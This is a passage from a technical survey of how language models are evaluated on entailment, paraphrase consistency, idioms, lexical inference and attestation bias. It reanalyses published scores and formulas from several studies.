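Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, ran twelve language models on AddOne and PLANE, and added a small test called CompComb. It has 45 triples such as *coat*, *trenchcoat* and *turncoat*. A trenchcoat is a coat and a turncoat is a traitor, and the model has to identify which is closer in meaning to *coat*. The twelve models came from four families, each represented by a small model, its instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow instructions) and a larger model.

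For AddOne and PLANE, the table gives weighted $F_1$ scores, multiplied by 100. Weighted $F_1$ is the average of the $F_1$ scores for the two labels, weighted by how common each label is. For CompComb, the table gives accuracy.

| Model | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77.97 | 36.70 | 66.67 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 18.01 | 33.73 | 72.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 78.49 | 35.35 | 45.93 |
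| Code Llama 7B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 95.56 |
| Code Llama 7B, instruction-tuned | 75.36 | 42.67 | 71.11 |
| Code Llama 13B | 54.92 | 33.33 | 93.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.58 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 20.87 | 34.57 | 73.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.62 | 38.14 | 71.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 29.61 | 33.33 | 73.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.76 | 36.84 | 45.19 |

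Dhar and colleagues conclude that neither size nor instruction tuning reliably helps, and that both often hurt. But three different models score exactly 78.49 on AddOne, and five score exactly 33.33 on PLANE. These ties suggest that the models gave the same answer to every pair, since models that made their own mistakes on hundreds of pairs would be unlikely to match to the second decimal place.

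The arithmetic bears this out. Suppose a model always gives one label, and that label is right for a share $p$ of the $n$ pairs. Then $m=n$ and $c=t=pn$, so the $F_1$ score for that label is $2p/(1+p)$. The other label never appears in the answers, so its $F_1$ is zero. Weighting by how common the labels are gives

$$F_{\text{weighted}}=p\cdot\frac{2p}{1+p}=\frac{2p^2}{1+p}.$$

On AddOne, 330 of the 387 test pairs are not entailed, so $p=0.8527$ and the formula gives 0.7849, the repeated score. On PLANE, a score of one third requires $6p^2-p-1=0$, whose only positive solution is $p=1/2$, so a constant answer would get that score on a set with equally many positive and negative items. Dhar and colleagues averaged each model's scores from two methods, letting it write an answer and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two options. An average that matches the constant score exactly suggests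 that both methods produced the constant answer.

These scores therefore can't show that phrase understanding got worse. On AddOne, a model that always answers "entailed" would score 3.8, and a coin toss would score about 57. When Gemma 2 drops from 78.49 to 29.61 after instruction tuning, it has mostly switched from answering "not entailed" to answering "entailed", and neither habit involves much attention to adjectives. On PLANE, a coin toss would score about 50, and all twelve models score below that, as happens when models heavily favor one label.

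The labels in AddOne are for adding an adjective to a sentence, and most of them are "not entailed". Dhar and colleagues describe the test in the opposite direction, from the sentence with the adjective to the sentence without it. In their example, a runner who set a new record set a record. Removing an adjective usually keeps a sentence true, so a competent model would answer "entailed" nearly every time. If the prompts followed the description, some instruction-tuned models could have scored low because they correctly answered a different question.

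CompComb does not have this problem, but with 45 triples the standard error of a score near 70% is about seven points. The difference between 77% for Gemma 2 2B and 73% for its instruction-tuned version is well within that. The drop to 45% for the larger Gemma is probably real, but it is hard to interpret because guessing would give about the same score.

Dhar and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the AddOne and PLANE labels from each model's internal state at every fifth layer. For CompComb, they checked whether the vector for *coat* was closer to the vector for *trenchcoat* than to the one for *turncoat*. Results were above a random baseline across models and layers and varied little with model size or tuning. For AddOne and PLANE, results usually peaked in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues take this to mean that the models encode how adjectives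 and nouns combine but often fail to use this information.

A probe can succeed without any information about the phrase as a whole. On AddOne, predicting the most common label for each adjective gives 92% accuracy, so a probe that detects only which adjective is present would do far better than chance. On PLANE, the label also depends heavily on the adjective's class. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not show whether the models use the detected information to answer.

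The twelve models date from 2023 and 2024 and have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and half are versions trained specifically for code. Their scores are weak evidence of how the large models of 2026 perform.

### Rewording a problem and keeping its content

In a paraphrase test, the researcher rewords a phrase so that the label should stay the same, rather than changing the phrase so that the label may change. If a model answers one version correctly and another wrongly, it had the knowledge for the problem and the wording caused the error.

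Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, compare this to testing a child's arithmetic with word problems. A child who gets a problem about 7 + 7 wrong may be unable to add, or may have misread the story. It takes several versions of the problem to tell which.

Let $\theta$ be a model's accuracy on all the rewordings of one problem. If someone picks two of them at random, the model gets both right with probability $\theta^2$ and both wrong with probability $(1-\theta)^2$. Srikanth and colleagues define *paraphrastic consistency* as the average over problems of the chance that one of these happens:

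$$P_C=\mathbb{E}\left[\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2\right]=1-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\theta(1-\theta)\right].$$

The second form follows because $\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2=1-2\theta(1-\theta)$. The quantity $\theta(1-\theta)$ is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer within one problem, so $P_C$ falls as answers vary more with the wording.

The same quantity gives the share of all the variation in correctness that comes from wording. If overall accuracy is $A$, the total variance is $A(1-A)$, and it splits into two parts:

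$$A(1-A)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}_{\text{differences between problems}}.$$

The share due to wording is the first part divided by the total, which equals $(1-P_C)/\bigl(2A(1-A)\bigr)$.

Three models could all be 80% accurate and differ completely on this measure:

- One gets every rewording of 80% of the problems right and every rewording of the rest wrong. Its $P_C$ is 1, and wording accounts for none of the variance.
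- Another gets 80% of the rewordings right on every problem. Its $P_C$ is $1-2(0.8)(0.2)=0.68$, the lowest possible at this accuracy, and wording accounts for all of the variance.
- A third gets half of the problems right in every wording, and 60% of the rewordings right on the other half. Then $\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(0.24)=0.12$, so $P_C=0.76$. The total variance is 0.16, so wording accounts for 75% of it.

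To measure $P_C$, Srikanth and colleagues collected ParaNLU, a data set of 1,000 problems and 7,782 rewordings written by people. A quarter of the problems give two events in a story and two possible explanations, and the model picks the more likely explanation. The other problems, from three sources including SNLI, give a hypothesis, usually with a premise, and a new fact that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, the premise is that a woman is throwing a bowling ball, the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike, and the new fact is that the ball falls in the gutter first. The writers reworded only the explanations or the new fact, and one of the researchers checked every rewording.

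The table shows results on the problems from SNLI. The last column applies the formula above to the published accuracy and consistency. Both $P_C$ and the accuracy on rewordings include a correction, because Srikanth and colleagues deliberately chose a mixture of easy and hard problems.

| Model | Accuracy on the ordinary test set | Accuracy on rewordings | $P_C$ | Share of variance due to wording |
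|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 55.7% | 52.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Two-way LSTM | 68.0% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 54% |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.7% | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.2% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 51% |
| GPT-3 Curie, prompted | 48.9% | 51.3% | 88.0% | 24% |

Consistency means little without accuracy. GPT-3 Curie, a small version of GPT-3, is consistent, but its accuracy is at chance level. On the story problems, the bag-of-words model and the LSTM both have a consistency ($P_C$) of 100% but an accuracy just above 50%. The constant answers on AddOne show the same pattern.

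DeBERTa leads RoBERTa, another pretrained transformer, by more than four points on the ordinary test set but trails it by four on the rewordings. Some of that gap may come from the sampling, because Srikanth and colleagues chose the problems by how confident RoBERTa was about them. Still, a ranking based on one wording per problem can evidently change when the problems are reworded.

Wording accounts for 37% to 45% of the variation in RoBERTa's correctness in each of the four groups of problems. These figures are slightly low, because the published method of estimating $P_C$ also pairs each rewording with itself. With about eight rewordings per problem, this underestimates the variance due to wording by about an eighth, so 38% should be nearer 43%. Either way, more than half of the variation comes from differences between problems rather than wording.

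That split is only a rough guide to how many errors come from language and how many from missing knowledge. The premise is never reworded, so if a model misreads it, that language error counts as a difference between problems. Some rewordings also require extra knowledge, so a knowledge error can count as a difference in wording. For example, Srikanth and colleagues would accept *The man saved 10% with a coupon* as a rewording of *The man got a discount*, but a model needs to know what coupons do to treat them alike.

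They also tested whether the inconsistency comes from annotation artifacts, which are patterns in how people wrote the data that reveal the label without any inference. They trained a model on the new facts alone, without the premise or hypothesis, and grouped the problems by whether it guessed the original label correctly. On the SNLI problems, RoBERTa's consistency was 91.4% where the guess was right, and an artifact was therefore likely, and 84.0% where it was wrong. On the problems about social norms, consistency was 90.9% where the guess was right and 93.5% where it was wrong. Artifacts therefore don't explain the inconsistency, which is present in both groups.

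Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy and consistency ($P_C$) both rose with each increase in pretraining data. The share of variance due to wording fell quickly up to 100 million tokens and then levelled off. Beyond that point, more pretraining removed wording errors and other errors in roughly equal proportion.

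More fine-tuning examples had the opposite effect. As the training data grew from 1% to 100% of the available examples (up to 75,200), accuracy rose and consistency fell. Part of the fall is due to the constant answer again, since models trained on 5% or less gave the same prediction for every problem and were therefore almost perfectly consistent. The experiment doesn't show that labelled data makes models worse at paraphrase, but it also gives no sign of the improvement that Bowman and colleagues had hoped in 2015 more data would bring.

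### Reworded entailment pairs

*Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) does something similar with ordinary premise-hypothesis pairs from the first three public entailment challenges. A program reworded the premise, the hypothesis or both, and crowd workers discarded rewordings that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. Verma and colleagues then checked the labels by hand and removed 52 pairs, about 4%, in which a rewording the crowd workers had accepted changed the correct label. This left 1,126 pairs.

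Accuracy on the original and reworded pairs was almost the same for every model. RoBERTa, for instance, went from 83.8% to 82.6%. Accuracy can stay steady even when many answers change, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. RoBERTa changed its answer on 8.0% of the pairs, BERT on 9.5%, GPT-3 on 10.1%, and a bag-of-words model and an LSTM on 15% to 17%. GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT but less stable. When both sentences were reworded, the three transformer models changed their answers on 12% to 14% of the pairs.

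RoBERTa changed its answer on 5.5% of the pairs it had got right and 20.9% of those it had got wrong, so some of its errors were evidently close calls that rewording could change. Applying the variance formula to RoBERTa's results gives wording a share of about 29% of the variance, less than on ParaNLU. One reason may be that a program wrote the rewordings. Srikanth and colleagues compared human rewordings with 7,295 automatic ones. On three of their four groups of problems, RoBERTa was more consistent on the automatic ones, which stayed closer to the original words. Automatic tests may therefore make models look more consistent than they are.

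### Recognising a paraphrase

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether two sentences mean the same thing. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) combines ten data sets that test this. Some contain only paraphrases and some contain none, such as SNLI pairs labeled neutral or contradiction. One of the mixed sets, PAWS-X, has pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning because of word order. The 2015 example of a soup bowl preparing a woman is similar.

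Michail and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a small pretrained transformer, on 49,401 PAWS-style English pairs. It made errors on only 15% of PAWS-X but labeled 32% of the SNLI pairs as paraphrases, although none of them are. Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024 given only a prompt, was close to chance on PAWS-X, with 45% errors, but wrongly accepted just 7% of the SNLI pairs. Averaged over the whole collection, the fine-tuned model had 27.5% errors and Llama 20.9%. Training on thousands of pairs with scrambled words had taught the small model to handle such pairs but not to recognize paraphrases in general. Replacing a quarter of the non-paraphrases in its training data with unrelated sentences lowered its average error rate only slightly, to 26.3%.

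Llama's errors depended on how the prompt was worded. On a set of 167 true paraphrases, it rejected 9% when the prompt used the word "paraphrases" and 35% when it used "semantically equivalent". It also made mistakes on very simple changes. Under all three versions of the prompt, it denied that *The girl was saddened by the disaster* and *The disaster saddened the girl* mean the same. It also rejected *The boy looked up the answer* paired with *The boy looked the answer up*. This last pair differs only in word order, so missing world knowledge can't explain the error.

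### Idioms and what phrases leave unsaid

Idioms isolate phrase meaning in a different way, because their meaning does not follow from their words. They were rare in Bowman's hand-tagged SNLI sample, so ordinary entailment data provides almost no evidence about them. In *Still a Pain in the Neck*, Shwartz and Dagan (2019) built six tests of phrase meaning, though these were not entailment tests. Some involve meaning shift, where a word loses its usual sense in a phrase, as *flea* does in *flea market*. Others involve a relation the phrase leaves implicit, such as olive oil being made *of* olives but baby oil being made *for* babies.

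They compared older word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, with context-dependent vectors from pretrained models, including BERT. The table gives the best accuracy of the context-dependent vectors on five of the tests, each a two-way choice.

| Test | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Is *take on* a single verb here? | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| Does *make a decision* just mean *decide*? | 82.5% | 83.8% |
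| Is this word literal in this compound? | 91.3% | 91.0% |
| Does this description fit the compound? | 54.3% | 77.8% |
| Does *warm* refer to temperature here? | 65.1% | 86.4% |

The models nearly matched people at noticing a shift in meaning but scored more than 20 points below them at working out what a phrase implies. Noticing that *flea* isn't literal in *flea market* is also easier than knowing what a flea market is. When Shwartz and Dagan had the models suggest replacements for words in non-literal phrases, the suggestions were mostly poor, and none of the models found that *diamond* in *diamond wedding* means sixtieth. The sixth test had models mark and classify phrases in running text, and the best one correctly identified only 8% of idiomatic verbs and missed 62% entirely.

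Both tests with large gaps require knowledge of the world as much as knowledge of words. Knowing that baby oil is for babies takes both vocabulary and common sense, as does the deli pair. However, these results are for models from 2018, and much larger models have since been trained on far more text.

### Combining statements in recent models

The closest evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 concerns whole claims rather than phrases. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models accept a claim that is mostly supported by its source but false in one part. Such tests usually make a claim false by changing its most obvious detail, such as a number, so a model can reject the claim by checking only that detail. Liu and colleagues instead kept that detail correct and made another part false, so that a model could detect the error only by combining several statements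 from the source. They used clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts, with about 200 claims of each kind.

The table shows how often models rejected the false claims about clinical trials.

| Model | Usual false claims | False only when statements are combined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.6% | 73.4% |

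All eight commercial models did worse on the new claims for every kind of source. The drop was two points for GPT-5.4 on tables, which could easily be chance with 200 claims, and nearly 27 points for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts. Larger versions of the openly available Qwen3 did better on the new claims than smaller ones, but the gap did not close.

Liu and colleagues gave the models extra help to find out where they went wrong. Listing the relevant facts separately made no consistent difference. Adding a description of how those facts fit together did help, and also adding the conclusion brought accuracy on trials and tables close to the maximum. Apparently, the models could find the facts but had trouble combining them.

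Telling a model to accept a claim only if every part had support made it reject more false claims, but also more true ones. With such a prompt, Gemini 3.0 Flash's results moved closer to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rejected about a quarter of the true claims about clinical trials. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two models differ mostly in how strict they are, not in how well they reason.

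## Tests that isolate background knowledge

Background knowledge can cause two opposite problems for an entailment model. The model may lack a fact that the inference needs, such as that Mexico and Peru are different countries. Or it may have memorized the hypothesis as true and answer without using the premise. Researchers have built separate tests for the two problems, since a memorized answer can look like an inference.

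### One changed word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word in the premise with another word or a short phrase. For example, *The man is holding a saxophone* became *The man is holding an electric guitar*, which is a contradiction under SNLI's same-event rule. Saxophone and electric guitar are co-hyponyms, meaning different members of the same category. The contradictions came from co-hyponyms and antonyms, and the entailments came from synonyms and more general words. The method also produced a few neutral pairs, such as a couple drinking wine and a couple drinking champagne.

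The design removes most other sources of difficulty. Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training set and in the pretrained word vectors that the models start from, so none of these words are unknown to the models. For countries and nationalities, the researchers chose replacements that were geographically or culturally close, such as Japan and China or Argentina and Spain. They discarded a sentence if the change created a two-word sequence that is rare in Wikipedia, which rules out changes such as "Michael Jordan" to "Michael Syria". Three crowd workers then checked every pair.

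This left 8,193 pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimate that people would label 94.1% of them correctly, compared with 87.7% of SNLI's own test pairs. They tested three models that predate pretrained transformers. Decomposable Attention matches each word with similar words in the other sentence and ignores word order. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder encodes sentences with several LSTMs. ESIM, also used in the MultiNLI tests, combines LSTMs with attention.

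| Model | SNLI test pairs | One-word test | One-word test, MultiNLI added to training | One-word test, SciTail added to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 68.2% | 60.1% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 74.9% | 67.7% |

A simple rule with no training at all scored 85.8%. It looks up the original word and its replacement in WordNet and answers "entailment" for a synonym or a more general word, "neutral" for a more specific one, and "contradiction" for antonyms or words with a close common ancestor. (KIM, a version of ESIM with WordNet relations built in, scored 83.5%.)

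The paper gives a caution about these scores only in a footnote. The test set has 7,164 contradictions, so a model that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4% and beat the WordNet rule. A model could therefore improve on this test by answering "contradiction" more often, without learning any new facts. The three neural models leaned towards "entailment" instead. On the 894 synonym pairs they scored 97.5%, 86.1% and 99.7%, in the order of the table, while the WordNet rule scored 70.5%. Glockner and colleagues doubt that the models recognised the synonyms, because the two sentences in each pair share all their other words. A model that treats heavy overlap as a sign of entailment will get such pairs right and the contradictions wrong.

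Accuracy on the contradictions varied a great deal with the kind of word.

| Changed word | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | Residual-Stacked-Encoder | ESIM | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 699 | 85.0% | 87.0% | 96.1% | 98.7% |
| Antonyms | 1,147 | 41.6% | 58.2% | 70.4% | 95.5% |
| Nationalities | 755 | 37.5% | 70.9% | 35.9% | 78.5% |
| Countries | 613 | 15.2% | 66.2% | 25.4% | 100.0% |
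| Ordinals (*fifth*, *16th*) | 663 | 2.1% | 5.4% | 21.0% | 40.7% |
| Planets | 60 | 31.7% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 100.0% |

The pattern arises partly because colors are common in photo captions and planets are rare, and partly because of the word vectors. *Mexico* and *Peru* appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are close together even though one country excludes the other. Similar vectors help a model link *sprinter* to *runner* but make it harder to tell Mars from Venus. Decomposable Attention does not update its word vectors during training, and its accuracy on contradictions fell steadily as the two words' vectors got closer, from 46.2% for the least similar group to 20.2% for the most similar.

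### How many examples a word pair needs

ESIM adjusts its word vectors during training, so it can learn from the examples which words are mutually exclusive. Glockner and colleagues counted how often each test word pair appeared in SNLI's contradiction training examples, with the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis.

| Times the word pair occurred in training contradictions | ESIM's accuracy |
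|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

About five examples seem to be enough for a given word pair, but WordNet has roughly 3.7 million pairs of co-hyponyms. Five labelled contradictions for each would come to more than 18 million sentence pairs, about 33 times as many as SNLI has for training, and would cover only one relation between single words.

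The estimate rests on a correlation, however, and nobody tested it by adding examples of chosen word pairs. Word pairs that occur a hundred times in photo captions are likely to be things like *red* and *blue*, and those that never occur to be countries and planets, so the frequent pairs may be easier for other reasons. Some learning must also carry over from one pair to another. ESIM got 40% of the unseen pairs right, and a model that has learned to separate Mexico from Peru has presumably moved Mexico's vector in a way that affects Chile too. Most of WordNet's co-hyponyms are also obscure words that few users would ever need. Eighteen million is best read as an upper limit, the number needed if a model learned word relations one pair at a time.

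Adding MultiNLI nearly doubled the training data and raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points. Adding SciTail, a set of 27,026 pairs made from science exams, changed accuracy by less than three points in either direction. Glockner and colleagues attribute this to differences between the data sets, but there are simpler reasons. SciTail is only about 5% of the size of SNLI's training set, and its only labels are "entailment" and "neutral", so it has no contradictions and therefore no examples of one word excluding another.

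### Swapping the words between the sentences

In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) tested whether models that correctly handle a word pair in one order also do so in the other. They took contradictions from the SNLI training set in which each sentence contains one of a pair of antonyms, such as *A soccer game occurring at sunset* and *A basketball game is occurring at sunrise*, and swapped the antonyms. The label stays the same because sunset and sunrise exclude each other.

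Swapping the word pairs lowered ESIM's accuracy from 97.0% to 93.3% and left Decomposable Attention's at 94.6%, while a simpler LSTM model without attention fell from 82.0% to 73.2%. But most of the swapped pairs also occur somewhere in SNLI in the new order. On the 40 that do not, ESIM scored 60%, Decomposable Attention 50% and the LSTM 40%. Decomposable Attention got 567 of the other 580 right, or 98%. With only 40 pairs, the standard error is about eight points, so the ranking of the three models means little, but Decomposable Attention's drop from 98% to 50% is far too large to be chance. The drop is also consistent with ESIM's 40% on unseen pairs in the one-word test.

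Decomposable Attention's answers followed the label that a word pair usually has in training. It answered "contradiction" for 98.5% of the swapped pairs whose words mostly occur in contradictions, and for 81% of those whose words mostly occur in neutral pairs. This suggests that the model relied on label frequencies rather than on what the words mean.

Results differed when one word was more general than the other. *A little girl hugs her brother on a footbridge* entails that siblings are on a bridge, but swapping *bridge* and *footbridge* makes the label neutral. On word pairs unseen in the new order, the models scored 69%, 78% and 56%, slightly better than on the swapped pairs as a whole. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues suggest that word vectors already carry information about which word is more general. They may be right, but the reported scores fit a group of just 36 pairs. When the swap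 changed the correct label, ESIM got only 31.5% right, and in most of their errors the models repeated the label of the original training pair.

Models still sometimes fail to treat contradiction as symmetric. In a small experiment with large language models and sentences about mathematics, *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that about a tenth of the pairs the models had labeled contradictions lost that label when the two sentences were swapped.

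### What one event implies about another

The burning car example from 2015 requires a fact about what happens in a situation, which a list of categories and opposites does not supply. *SherLIiC* (Schmitt and Schütze, 2019) tests such links between events. Some of its pairs depend on word meaning, for example that granting something means giving it. Others depend on what people in a role usually do, or on how a familiar situation goes. For example, the president of a place represents it, someone who interviews an author asks that author something, and an organisation that claims a territory wants it.

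They extracted relations between named people, places and organisations from a large collection of web pages. A pair of relations $A$ and $B$ became a candidate only if entities linked by $A$ were very much more likely than others to be linked by $B$ as well:

$$\frac{P(B\mid A)}{P(B)}\ge 1000.$$

Candidates also had to pass tests of statistical significance and of variety in the entities. Crowd workers then read $A$ as a fact and judged whether $B$ was *certain*. They accepted a third of the 3,985 candidates. Since every candidate had passed the filter, knowing that two relations tend to occur together is little help in telling the accepted candidates from the rejected ones.

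ESIM, trained on MultiNLI, had an $F_1$ score of 0.531 on the entailments, compared with 0.499 for answering "entailment" every time. It found 83% of the true entailments, but only 39% of the pairs it labeled as entailment were correct, and a third of all pairs in the test are entailments. Comparing the average word vectors of the two relations did better, at 0.559, and the best method, which added vectors learned from the relations themselves, reached 0.605. These methods had the advantage of a cut-off tuned on part of the data, which ESIM did not have. Six existing collections of inference rules, combined, contained about half of the entailments. ESIM had apparently learned very little from hundreds of thousands of ordinary training pairs about what follows from claiming a territory.

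Large language models do not need training on the task, but their answers depend on how a question about events is phrased. *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk* (2024) asked eight of them whether one verb entails another, using three phrasings. Llama 3 got 40.5%, 27.1% and 62.5% right, and GPT-3.5 got 19.7%, 2.4% and 51.4%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this set, as Vicuna did in one phrasing by accepting every pair. To score 2.4%, GPT-3.5 must have distinguished the entailing verb pairs from the others almost perfectly and then answered in the wrong direction, unless the phrasing asked for the reverse of what the labels record.

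One way to avoid the phrasing problem is to compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, which requires no question. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) did this with 35 language models without instruction tuning. One sentence in each pair describes an unlikely but possible event, such as a car getting a parking ticket from an explorer, and the other describes an impossible event, such as a car getting a parking ticket from a brake. Earlier tests had mostly compared impossible events with typical ones, and models do well on those. In the hardest version of the new test, where the impossible word fits the topic and the possible word does not, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Smaller models often did better than larger ones.

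The 2015 error about the girl and the ocean may likewise have come from an association between words. But a model that gives a word a high probability does not necessarily judge the resulting sentence to be plausible. It may give *brake* a high probability after *car* because the words often occur together, and still might answer correctly if asked whether brakes write parking tickets. Michaelov and colleagues tested how far knowledge of the world shapes a model's predictions, which does not settle whether the model has that knowledge.

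Entailment models used as automatic scorers also treat events that are only mentioned as events that happened. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) describes a scorer that gave high entailment scores to hypotheses in which an anticipated event had happened, as if a man who anticipated cold weather on his trip must have encountered it. The scorer made the same error with reported speech and accusations.

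### Answering from memory

The standard test for the opposite failure is Levy/Holt, named after Omer Levy and Xavier Holt, whose data it combines. The premise and hypothesis each have one predicate and name the same two things. *Geysers are common to New Zealand* entails *Geysers are found in New Zealand*, but not vice versa. Researchers mostly use the subset in which entailment holds in only one direction and each pair appears in both orders, so half of its 1,784 test pairs are entailments. A model that relies only on sentence similarity can therefore do no better than chance. Like the deli pair, these items depend on what one phrase about an action implies about another.

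Because the names are real, a model may be able to judge whether the hypothesis is true from its training, without the premise. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls a statement *attested* if the model labels it true when given the statement alone. Attestation bias is the tendency to answer "entailment" because the hypothesis is attested, regardless of the premise. The task is to judge how likely the hypothesis is given the premise, $P(H\mid P)$, but a biased model's answer is closer to the probability of the hypothesis alone, $P(H)$.

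Background knowledge that links a premise to a hypothesis differs from knowledge that the hypothesis is true. Suppose the premise is *George Bush was the Governor of Texas* and the hypothesis is *George Bush is a politician from Texas*. Knowing that governors are politicians makes it possible to infer the hypothesis from the premise. Remembering that Bush is a politician from Texas also produces the right answer, but it would produce the same answer if the premise were *George Bush resided in Texas*, which does not entail the hypothesis.

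In the random-premise test, McKenna and colleagues kept every hypothesis and replaced the premise's predicate with a random one that suits the same types of thing. The correct label is then almost always "no entailment", though a manual check found that 9.6% of the new pairs were entailments by accident. They gave three models a prompt with four solved examples. LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to answer "entailment" when it classified the hypothesis as true as when it did not. The ratio was 2.0 for PaLM-540B and 2.2 for GPT-3.5, whose rates were 41.3% and 18.8%. The accidental entailments could produce such a gap only if they were concentrated among the hypotheses that the model classified as true. LLaMA and PaLM had no training beyond pretraining, so the bias must arise there, and the further training that GPT-3.5 received did not remove it.

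The paper describes a second shortcut, relative frequency bias. A model is more likely to answer "entailment" if the hypothesis has a more common predicate than the premise. This often gives the right answer, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and entailment runs from the specific to the general. For example, sprinting entails running. McKenna and colleagues measured the bias on random premises, replacing names with placeholders such as *location X* so that the models could not rely on memory. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely, respectively, to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis had the more common predicate.

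To see how the biases affect ordinary scores, they split the unaltered pairs by whether each shortcut gives the right answer. On their scale, guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Model | Memory agrees with the label | Memory disagrees | Frequency agrees with the label | Frequency disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
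| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

Any model that uses memory at all will show some gap, because the split separates the pairs where memory helps from those where it hurts. A model can score near zero on the second group without ignoring the premise, since a correct inference and a wrong remembered answer may roughly cancel out. But GPT-3.5's gap of 74 points means that its memory affected its answers about as much as its reading of the premise did. On RTE-1, an older entailment set with longer and more varied sentences, PaLM's gap was under four points and GPT-3.5's was 37. GPT-4 also did worse where a shortcut gave the wrong answer.

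### Taking away the names

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore whether the statements are true. When McKenna and colleagues added this instruction, GPT-3.5's acceptance rate on random premises fell from 41.3% to 39.0% for attested hypotheses and from 18.8% to 17.6% for the others, so the ratio between the two rates stayed at 2.2.

Another remedy is to change the names so that memory has nothing to work on. The predicates stay the same, and so do the labels. *India exports tons of rice* becomes a sentence about *location X* and *food Y*, or about real names drawn from the rarest or the most common in a news collection. The next table gives recall, the share of true entailments that a model accepts. The last two columns are calculated from the published recall $R$ and precision $P$ (the share of accepted pairs that are true entailments). When half the pairs are entailments,

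$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+R\left(1-\frac{1}{2P}\right).$$

| Model | Recall, original names | Recall, placeholders | Recall, rare names | Recall, common names | Accuracy, original names | Accuracy, common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4 | 66.9 | 63.8 | 53.7 | 67.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2 | 50.8 | 58.7 | 52.4 | 73.9% | 65.4% |

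McKenna and colleagues stress how sharply recall falls, and they conclude that models use names as an index to their memories. Recall was lower with common names than with rare ones, so they also suggest that the more a model has read about something, the worse it draws new inferences about it. Accuracy fell less than recall. GPT-3.5 lost 37 points of recall but only about three points of accuracy, because it also wrongly accepted far fewer pairs when the statements were unfamiliar. The original names had mostly made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer "entailment", whether or not that was correct. PaLM lost more than eight points of accuracy, so its correct answers depended more on the names.

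Replacing names with placeholders reduced the effect of memory. The gap between pairs where memory agrees with the label and pairs where it doesn't fell from 57 points to 18 for LLaMA, from 74 to 48 for GPT-3.5 and from 48 to 12 for PaLM. But the average gap for relative frequency widened from 10 points to 16. Without names, the models seem to have relied more on how common the predicates were.

### Turning the bias to use

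Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, left the bias in place and arranged the question so that answering from memory would be correct. A language model rewrites the premise into several versions that it treats as true and answers the entailment question for each, and the method then combines the answers.

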